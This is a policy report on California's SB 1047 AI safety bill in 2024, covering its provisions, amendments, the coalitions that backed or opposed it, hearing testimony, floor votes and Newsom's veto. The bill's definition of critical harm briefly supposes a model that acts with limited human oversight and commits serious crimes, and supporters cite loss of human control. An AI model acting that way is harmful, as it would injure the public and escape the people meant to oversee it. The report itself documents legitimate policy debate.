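# Who Supported and Opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Whether the Coalitions Explain the Veto

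## The bill, its history and the kinds of group involved

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

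The campaign over the bill involved AI researchers, technology companies, trade associations, unions, members of Congress and many kinds of advocacy group. Two questions about them remain: which organisations and people supported the bill, opposed it or took no recorded position, and whether silence or opposition from civil-rights, privacy and AI-ethics groups, whose main concern is the harm AI already does, contributed to the veto.

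### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed the main duties on developers of "covered models", defined as models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, at a market price of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would also have produced a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

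No existing model met the test. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put 10^26 operations at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model of the day. The committee acknowledged that the number was a rough proxy for danger. A model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, while models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Fine-tuning worried the committee more. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of further training, while leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion. With the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer would have remained responsible for modifications far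 larger than those known to alter a model's behaviour.

What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", a term with four branches:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or for which it provides precise instructions;
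- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and give the Attorney General the unredacted protocol on request. The shutdown requirement applied only to training runs, models and copies under the developer's control,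 so developers did not have to be able to shut down models that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 1 January 2026, have an independent firm carry out a yearly audit. Operators of large computing clusters had lesser duties. They had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut off their access.

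Under the bill, employees could take their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and a developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of covered models, and it applied even to warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. For a violation that caused death, injury or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

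The last large element was CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups computing power they could not afford. The bill provided only for a 14-member consortium to design a framework for the cluster, preferably within the University of California, though supporters often spoke as if the bill would build the cluster itself. Even the consortium's work depended on money from a later budget.

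### How a bill moves in California

In California, the legislator who introduces and carries a bill is its author. The California Board of Psychology's *Definitions of Common Terms* (2018) defines a sponsor as the private person or group that developed the bill and advocates its passage. In Congress, however, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill, as Micheli (2024) notes in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047, and three other senators were coauthors. Its co-sponsors were three outside organisations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

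A bill starts in its author's house, which for SB 1047 was the 40-member Senate, and goes first to committees that examine its policy and cost. A committee can pass the bill, pass it with amendments, reject it or hold it in a "suspense file" for a later hearing. Before each hearing, staff prepare an analysis that typically lists the organisations for and against the bill, as the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* explains. Each entry on the list is a registered position. An organisation can register support or opposition, or make its position depend on stated changes by registering "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended".

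After a bill passes a floor vote in the first house, it goes through the same stages in the other, which for SB 1047 was the 80-member Assembly. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature or veto it. He normally has 12 days to decide in the first year of a two-year session and 30 in the second, according to Disability Rights California's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*. SB 1047 reached the governor at the end of a second year, with a deadline of 30 September.

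The Legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house within 60 days (California State Assembly, 2021). That requires 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, so an override would have needed at least six more there. The Legislature had not overridden the veto when the period ended on 30 November 2024.

### From introduction to veto

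Most of the dates in this table come from two legislative tracking services, FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) and LegiScan (*Bill Texts*, 2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 2 April | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears it |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it |
| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee hears it and proposes extensive amendments; a new text follows on 20 June |
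| 15 August | Wiener amends it again as it clears a key Assembly committee; new texts follow on 19 and 22 August |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it |
| 29 August | The Senate concurs in the Assembly's changes |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The bill changed a good deal as it moved through the legislature, so a letter written in April may object to a provision that was gone by September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of 20 March, which had no cost threshold and covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that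 made this determination escaped most of the other duties. It had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false statement could be a crime, and send it to the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator within the state's Department of Technology.

By 5 June the bill included the $100 million condition, and its exemption had been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to judge a model before training it but could not judge it without training it. This was an overstatement, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model under the bill's safeguards. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it made little sense to ask developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. Its remedy was one a business lobby was unlikely to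 choose, because the June amendments abolished the exemption and left developers of covered models no way to avoid the main duties.

The same amendments made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with an outright ban. They also moved the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, and let the division revise the computing thresholds. As a concession to open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, the amendments stopped applying the shutdown duty to modified copies outside the original developer's control.

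The August amendments mostly went in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that they were meant to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley, and some followed recommendations from the AI company Anthropic. Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, summarized them for the group in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, and expanded the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine. They also removed the penalty of perjury, though existing law on false documents still applied. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" that earlier versions required. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no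 duties as a developer. Civil penalties against developers now required actual harm or an imminent threat.

Consumer Watchdog, a consumer advocacy group, took this last change to mean that the Attorney General could seek only a court order, and only after a catastrophe. The final text does not support that reading, because it also allowed damages, and penalties for an imminent threat. Not every change favoured developers. The August text required them to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, whereas the earlier text had them send these to the regulator. It also made the state's rules for auditors binding. The version that reached Newsom started compulsory audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

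### AI safety groups and AI ethics groups

Advocates of AI regulation fall roughly into two camps, and whether the coalitions explain the veto of SB 1047 depends on the difference between them. AI safety groups are mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The Center for AI Safety, which has ties to one of the bill's co-sponsors, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, another AI safety group, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. These groups usually want the type of law SB 1047 would have been, one that binds developers of the most capable models before release, whatever the models are for, with requirements such as testing, audits, incident reports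 and a way to switch a system off.

An AI ethics group is mainly concerned with present harm, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* reflects these concerns. It called for protection against algorithmic discrimination and abusive data practices, notice when an automated system is in use, and a human alternative to it. The principles of TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, also reflect them, calling for people to have a say over the technology that decides their access to jobs, housing and healthcare. Such groups usually seek laws that regulate how a system is used, with little regard to what it cost to train. One example is Colorado's SB 205, which the law blog Inside Global Tech discussed alongside SB 1047 and described as a landmark anti-discrimination law. In California, the Assembly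 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists AB 2930, on automated decision tools, in the same session as SB 1047. SB 1047 would not have covered an inexpensive program that screened out disabled job applicants, even if it hurt many people.

The same people can hold both sets of fears. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter whose list of risks included deepening inequality, misinformation and human extinction. Some organisations fit neither label well. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047 alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but its director, Teri Olle, spoke chiefly about economic power when the bill passed. In Senator Scott Wiener's press release, she said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", though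 she added that the bill could prevent serious harm. Concentrated power is also one of the three concerns in TechEquity's principles, and CalCompute, which would have offered computing power outside the large companies, addresses it more directly than anything else in the bill. Counting every supporter of SB 1047 as a safety group would therefore misclassify one of its three co-sponsors.

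## The Legislature's record of positions, testimony and votes

Committee staff recorded the supporters and opponents of SB 1047 in their analyses of the bill. For the hearing of 18 June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents. Two more groups said they would support the bill if Wiener amended it, and another two opposed it unless he did. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups or small firms, and almost all the opponents were business associations. No civil-rights organisations were on either side.

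### How a group gets onto a list

Registering a position takes little more than a letter to the committee before the hearing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, reminded the audience in June that they could also submit written testimony through its website, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

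Whether a committee lists a group's position can depend on when the group's letter arrived. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that it had received no "timely" opposition to SB 53, an AI bill that Wiener carried the following year, so some opposition may have arrived late. For SB 393, a housing bill that its author completely rewrote in June 2024, the committee counted only letters that arrived after the rewrite. A group that had written earlier and did not write again would have been left off that list, whatever it thought of the new text.

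The four labels are also less detailed than the letters behind them. In April the Future of Life Institute registered plain support for SB 1047, yet the analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quotes its request for limits on private donations to CalCompute, because it feared they would give large AI companies influence over the project. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, registered plain opposition but praised CalCompute. Either group could have bargained with the bill's author by choosing a conditional label.

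Groups routinely drop their opposition to a bill in exchange for amendments. At a hearing on 2 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the Amalgamated Transit Union and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) withdrew their opposition to a bill about the inspector general of BART, the Bay Area's rail system, because the committee had amended it. BART's position was "support if amended". The state chamber of commerce also dropped its opposition to a pesticide bill that year, moving to neutral after amendments narrowed the bill (CalChamber, 2024).

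The June analysis of SB 1047 had no heading for neutral groups. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sent its policy director to the hearing to answer technical questions, but it takes no position on legislation, so it does not appear among the registered positions.

### The list of 18 June

The privacy committee listed names without describing the organisations, so sorting them takes some judgement.

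| Position | Type | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | AI safety and AI policy groups, including student groups | 15 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, AI Safety Student Team (Harvard), Apart Research, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, Civic AI Security Program, FAR AI, Gladstone AI, KIRA Center, MIT AI Alignment, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Safe AI Future, The Future Society |
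| Support | Start-ups, investors and other firms | 19 | AE Studio, Causative Labs, Denizen, Depict.ai, Elicit, Enh Alpha, Fathom Radiant, General Agents, General Proximity, Higher Ground Labs, Lionheart Ventures, Loveable Labs, Momentum, Mythos Ventures, New Media Studio, Normative, Panoplia Laboratories, Paper Farms, White Space Marketing Group |
| Support | Civic and community groups | 3 | Economic Security California Action (listed as Economic Security Project Action), Indivisible CA StateStrong, Latino Community Foundation |
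| Support | Unions | 1 | SEIU California |
| Support | Universities | 1 | Chapman University |
| Support if amended | Privacy and digital-rights groups | 2 | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Oakland Privacy |
| Oppose | Technology trade associations | 5 | Chamber of Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Consumer Technology Association, Software and Information Industry Association, TechNet |
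| Oppose | General and regional business groups | 6 | California Chamber of Commerce, California Manufacturers and Technology Association, Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, Los Angeles County Business Federation, National Federation of Independent Business, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Oppose | Associations and firms from other industries | 7 | Acclamation Insurance Management Services, Allied Managed Care, Association of National Advertisers, California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, California Land Title Association, Flasher Barricade Association, Insights Association |
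| Oppose | Business group on lawsuits and liability | 1 | Civil Justice Association of California |
| Oppose unless amended | Trade associations | 2 | BSA The Software Alliance, California Life Sciences |

Some of these placements are debatable. Gladstone AI is a company, but its business is advising on AI risks. Higher Ground Labs invests in technology for progressive campaigns and could be grouped with the civic groups. A few of the smaller firms are hard to identify from their names. Encode Justice belongs with the safety groups for its work on this bill, although its founder described it to the committee as a movement for "safe, equitable AI", which covers both camps of AI advocacy.

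AI safety groups and firms, nearly all of them technology firms, made up 34 of the 39 supporters, or 87 per cent. Reclassifying a few names would not change the overall picture. The other five supporters were SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation, Indivisible CA StateStrong (part of a progressive activist network), Chapman University and Economic Security California Action, which was one of the bill's co-sponsors. Only the first four came from outside those circles and had not helped to write the bill. SEIU California is among the largest unions in the state, but it counts as one name here, the same as a student club at Harvard.

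The opposition extended further beyond the technology industry, though only to other businesses. It included the state's title insurers and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents companies that set up barriers and warning lights around roadworks. Neither group was likely to train an AI model at a cost of $100 million. They may have worried about the cost of AI tools built on such models, or they may have just joined other business groups on a letter. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and a coalition of "labs, startups, and other entities", including The Future Society, wrote jointly in support. The 39 supporters and 19 opponents therefore did not send 58 separate letters, and staff did not record who had signed which.

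None of the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had registered a position in its own name on either side. EFF and Oakland Privacy were the only established privacy or AI ethics groups on the list.

The claim that such groups' silence helped defeat the bill starts from that absence, but the list offers little further support because it doesn't show why a group is missing. The group may have disliked the bill, preferred to spend its time on another one, lacked the staff to follow SB 1047, written too late, or never heard of it. The list also doesn't show how much effort a group made, since a group that spent months lobbying gets one line and so does a group that added its name to someone else's letter. It is a poor measure of influence too, since supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one in June and Newsom still vetoed the bill in September.

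### Changes between April and August

The Senate Judiciary Committee had published an earlier list for its hearing on 2 April, with 41 supporters and nine opponents. Thirty-six supporters were on both lists. SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University were new in June. Five names had gone:

- the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group;
- ForHumanity, which develops audits for AI systems;
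- the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit;
- Imbue, an AI company;
- the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity, the only union on the April list.

At least one of the five had not defected. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said at the June hearing that the institute supported the bill, although the committee's list did not include it. The bill had moved from the Senate to the Assembly, and the other four may simply not have written to the new committee. Each list had one union, with SEIU California replacing the iron workers on the second.

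Staff in the two houses described much the same supporters differently. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee called them "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", although it had listed only one labour organisation. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "a variety of advocacy groups". Thirty-six members of the coalition were the same in both months, although someone who relied on these summaries would have thought its character had changed.

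The opposition grew from nine groups in April to 21. All nine stayed, ten joined them, and two others opposed the bill unless it was amended. Only two of the ten newcomers, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had an obvious connection to the technology industry. The rest included small-business groups, title insurers and fuel retailers. By then Wiener had added the $100 million condition, which should have reassured small businesses. But the bill had also passed the Senate, so it was more likely to become law and groups had more reason to oppose it.

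No organisation's listed position changed between April and June. The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and relaxed the standard of care, which gave the business groups more reason to reconsider. The business coalition still opposed the bill in a letter to the Assembly dated 23 August, the day after the last amended text. The letter, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), called the bill "well-intentioned" but objected that it regulated the technology itself. Narrower wording had been enough to turn the state chamber neutral on the pesticide bill, but the coalition objected to the basic design of SB 1047, so no amount of narrowing would have satisfied it.

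### Who spoke at the June hearing

The privacy committee allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give their name, organisation and position at the microphone.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan, for Economic Security California Action, were the main witnesses in support. Representatives of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action then stated their support, followed by Klein. Kimberly Rosenberger of SEIU arrived during the opponents' turn and also spoke in support. In all, five organisations supported the bill, including the three co-sponsors. EFF's representative, who also spoke during the opponents' turn, said it would support the bill if amended.

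Opponents outnumbered supporters. Their main witnesses were Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce and a scientist, unnamed in the transcript, from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. Representatives of ten more organisations then spoke in opposition, including BSA and California Life Sciences, which both repeated that they opposed the bill unless amended. California Life Sciences wanted an exemption for its industry. A machine-learning engineer who did not name an organisation also spoke against the bill.

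Twelve organisations spoke against the bill at the hearing and five spoke for it, although the written lists had more supporters than opponents. None of the 19 firms listed as supporters sent anyone in its own name. Attendance is probably a better sign of sustained effort than a signature, but it also favours associations that already employ lobbyists in Sacramento. One woman, for example, registered the opposition of both the Consumer Technology Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance in a single sentence. The list of opponents also omitted the Bay Area Council, an employers' group that spoke against the bill at the hearing.

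Much of the testimony concerned whether the bill required anything new. Kagan pointed out that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar safety measures in Seoul a month earlier, and argued that companies that kept these voluntary promises would be at a disadvantage if their competitors did not. Daylami described the committee's amendments as the most substantial changes to date, but said they did little to address the Chamber's main concerns, including developers' liability for what other people did with their models. The weather scientist conceded that the bill would not cover his company's model, but feared that rules for the largest models would hold back the smaller companies that build on them. When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin questioned him, he said that his company might one day spend $100 million on training too.

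Irwin also asked how long the safety tests would take. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, estimated that testing the models then available would take a single-digit number of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, he estimated that testing would cost a single-digit percentage of that amount. No other witness gave figures for the burden of testing. Wiener had invited Painter, and METR does this kind of testing, but Painter was the only expert at the table whose organisation had no position on the bill.

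Wiener presented the bill as "light-touch regulation". He said he had turned down requests for government licences, liability without fault and a right for private citizens to sue. He also told the committee that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done the safety evaluation. According to the committee's analysis, however, the version before the members also let the Attorney General act on an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

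Bauer-Kahan said nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm. Opponents agreed that mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure were worth preventing, but disputed how to prevent them and who should be liable. None of the four main witnesses discussed discrimination or surveillance, the central concerns of AI ethics groups. A legislator who followed the bill only through this hearing would have thought the dispute was between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about the cost of regulation.

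### The roll calls and the arithmetic of an override

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that the privacy committee approved the bill 8–0. All eight votes came from Democrats. The three Republicans, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, did not vote. Patterson had told Wiener that he did not think the bill's aim was "crazy" and was not saying he would oppose it, but that he had not had time to hear from everyone the amendments would affect.

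The table compares the three floor votes with the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The May tally comes from the privacy committee's analysis, and the two August tallies come from a mirror of Wikipedia's article on the Act. Absences, abstentions and any vacant seats count as "no vote".

| Floor vote in 2024 | Yes | No | No vote | Needed to override | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
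| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 | 27 | 5 above |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 16 | 54 | 6 short |
| Senate, 29 August (concurrence) | 30 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 3 above |

Republican opposition to the bill grew over the summer. Only one senator voted against it in May, so at most one Republican opposed it then. Nine senators voted against it in August, and the California Target Book, a guide to the state's politics, counts nine Republicans and 31 Democrats in the Senate. The totals fit a party-line vote with one Democrat not voting, but they cannot prove it. The August text was in most respects easier on developers than the one the Senate had passed in May, so stricter terms are unlikely to explain the added opposition.

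The Assembly did not vote strictly along party lines. FastDemocracy records 48 members voting yes, including two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, so at most 46 Democrats voted for the bill. At least 16 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats, about a quarter, therefore did not vote for it.

An override would have needed votes from those 16 Democrats. It requires two-thirds of the whole membership of each house, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The bill's supporters in the Senate exceeded that threshold. In the Assembly, the 16 Democrats were more than enough to make up the shortfall if all 48 supporters also voted to override. But each Democrat who switched would have had to defy a governor of their own party over a bill they had declined to support even before he vetoed it.

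## Campaigners, unions and AI workers who asked Newsom to sign

After the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August, the bill needed only Newsom's decision. In September, a performers' union, two women's groups, more than 120 artists and about as many current and former employees of AI companies asked him to sign it. None of them had been on the committees' lists in April or June. They joined three organisations that had promoted the bill with Wiener since February.

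### The three co-sponsors

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It argued mainly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it relied on the authority of experts rather than speaking for a membership. In the co-sponsors' joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, warned that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly and called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Calvin also responded to the charge that regulation would slow the industry down, saying in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office, that testing requirements would drive both safety and innovation.

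In The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that signing the bill could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", a reference to the governor who signed California's pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966. He argued that Newsom's signature would matter well beyond California because the rest of the country follows the state's lead on important regulation.

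Encode Justice, an organisation of young activists, presented the bill as protection for their generation. When Wiener introduced it, the group's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the bill's guardrails would protect "our generation and future generations of Californians". She also welcomed the "youth input" in the text, but her statement in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, another release from Wiener's office, did not identify which provisions came from it. After the veto, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, said young people should not have to inherit the damage AI causes. His examples were a disrupted financial system, a power grid shut down and biological weapons. A safety group could have listed the same dangers, but Encode Justice also brought a constituency, and the co-sponsors counted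 more than 100 youth leaders among the bill's supporters. They did not name them, so the figure shows that Encode Justice could mobilise a network but is little evidence of what young Californians in general thought.

Economic Security California Action backed the bill for other reasons. It is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national group that campaigns to "build economic power for all Americans" (Economic Security California Action, 2024). When the bill was introduced, Teri Olle, the California group's director, objected that a handful of companies dominated the AI market, and hoped that CalCompute would help other people work on healthcare and disaster response. She did not mention catastrophe. Critics of concentrated markets had another reason to like the bill as introduced, because it would have required cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish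 their prices and avoid price discrimination.

In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability of Big Tech* (2024), Olle regretted the loss of "responsible guardrails" and of a chance to give more people access to the technology. But amendments had already weakened the bill's access provision by requiring a plan for CalCompute instead of its creation. Olle's group ended up promoting a bill whose binding duties almost entirely concerned catastrophic risk.

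The Future of Life Institute also raised corporate power, writing that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework" in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April. The institute wanted compulsory audits by independent firms or audits by the new regulator, and Wiener's bill later required independent audits. It also asked Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for damage from cyberattacks and from crimes committed by a model, arguing that developers could hardly assess such a figure in early tests. The threshold stayed in the bill.

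Two former defence officials also endorsed the bill in February, so concern about catastrophe was never confined to AI safety groups. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Andrew Weber had overseen nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Weber said that everyone would be at considerable risk if an adversary stole a powerful system from a leading laboratory, and that developers therefore needed to take significant cybersecurity precautions.

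### What organised labour did

The ironworkers and SEIU California registered their support while legislators were still amending the bill, before the celebrity campaign of September. SEIU has nearly two million members nationally, so its California branch was a powerful ally. Its reasons are hard to establish because its representative at the June hearing stated the union's position without explaining it.

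The co-sponsors' statement on the day of the veto named the California Federation of Labor Unions, also known as the California Labor Federation, and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) among the bill's supporters. Neither had been on the lists in April or June. The co-sponsors gave no date or reason for either union's support, and they had an interest in making their coalition look broad. Their statement is reasonable evidence that the two unions backed the bill, but it is weaker than a letter or a registered position, and it doesn't show how hard either union worked.

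The co-sponsors also counted the ironworkers and the AI company Imbue as supporters, so neither seems to have withdrawn its support when it dropped off the committees' lists between April and June.

SB 1047 barely addressed the issues unions usually raise about AI. It did not limit layoffs or the surveillance of workers. The provision closest to labour law was its protection for whistleblowers, which mattered mostly to people who worked on very large models. In February 2026 the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, pressed Newsom on what she called the "true issues surrounding AI", according to the news report *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence*. Union leaders wanted him to protect workers whom AI might replace or monitor. Gonzalez's priorities in 2026 do not establish the federation's reasons in 2024, but they make it unlikely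 that catastrophic risk was ever its main concern.

### SAG-AFTRA and the performers' bills

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other performers, called on Newsom to sign SB 1047 in a post on X on 10 September 2024. The next day, The Verge published the union's letter to him in an article by Garrison Lovely. In the letter, the union described the bill's requirement that developers test for and guard against disasters, such as attacks on infrastructure or the making of biological weapons. It said it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because its members had already suffered from deepfake pornography made without their consent and from the theft of their likenesses. It called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

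The bill would not have dealt with either of those injuries, because a fake video of an actor falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. SAG-AFTRA argued by analogy that a loosely regulated technology had harmed performers early and that the public could expect worse. Jason George, an actor and board member who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, made the same point when he called performers "the canaries in the coal mine".

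The union was pursuing the protection of its members elsewhere, with a good deal of success. The 2023 strike lasted 118 days and ended in a contract under which studios must obtain performers' informed consent before making digital replicas of them, and must pay them. In September 2024 two bills that built on that contract were also waiting for the governor. SAG-AFTRA summarised them in its account of the signing:

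- AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness stand in for work the person would have done. Whether such a term is valid depends on how specifically it describes the intended uses and on whether a lawyer or union represented the performer.
- AB 1836 bars the use of a dead performer's voice or likeness in a digital replica without the consent of the estate. It removed exemptions in existing law for film, television and other audiovisual works.

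Newsom signed both bills on 17 September at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, beside its president, Fran Drescher. She called it "a momentous day" and thanked him for recognising that performers matter. He still had three dozen AI bills to decide on, Fortune (2024) reported, and SB 1047 was the most significant of them.

SAG-AFTRA's leaders seem to have meant what they wrote in support of SB 1047. The union asked Newsom to sign it a week before securing the bills it needed most, when antagonising him carried some risk, and its leaders kept asking afterwards. Drescher, chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher and 12 members of the national board signed the artists' letter of 24 September. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, the union had never before backed an AI bill that did not directly concern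 its own industry.

By 17 September Newsom had given the union what its members could use in their next contract, and a veto of SB 1047 would take none of it away. An anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them thought the signing ceremony was "intentional misdirection", meant to leave the impression that he had signed every AI bill they cared about. The same source said that many others trusted the governor. This second-hand account does not establish that Newsom planned it, but the ceremony could have made a veto politically easier even if he did not.

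SAG-AFTRA had also worked harder for its own bills. Jodi Long, its Los Angeles president, testified for AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Crabtree-Ireland said Fisher's approaches to the governor's office were important in getting the legislation approved. The union did not speak at the June hearing on SB 1047.

### Employees of the AI companies

On 9 September, the day SB 1047 reached Newsom, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement asking for the bill to become law. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories. Other reports gave figures ranging from just over 100 to more than 110, and the bill's co-sponsors later gave "120+".

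The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team researching how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI, also signed.

In the passages that reporters quoted, they argued only from the risk of catastrophe. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

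The claim about feasibility was the more useful of the two. Many people outside the industry had warned of catastrophe, but these signatories included people who knew how the companies built and tested models, so they could answer the opponents' claim that the bill's requirements were unworkable. Their judgement agreed with what Chris Painter of METR had told legislators in June.

Employees also had a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower provisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees who had spoken out about the company, supported the bill, and The Verge linked their support to those provisions.

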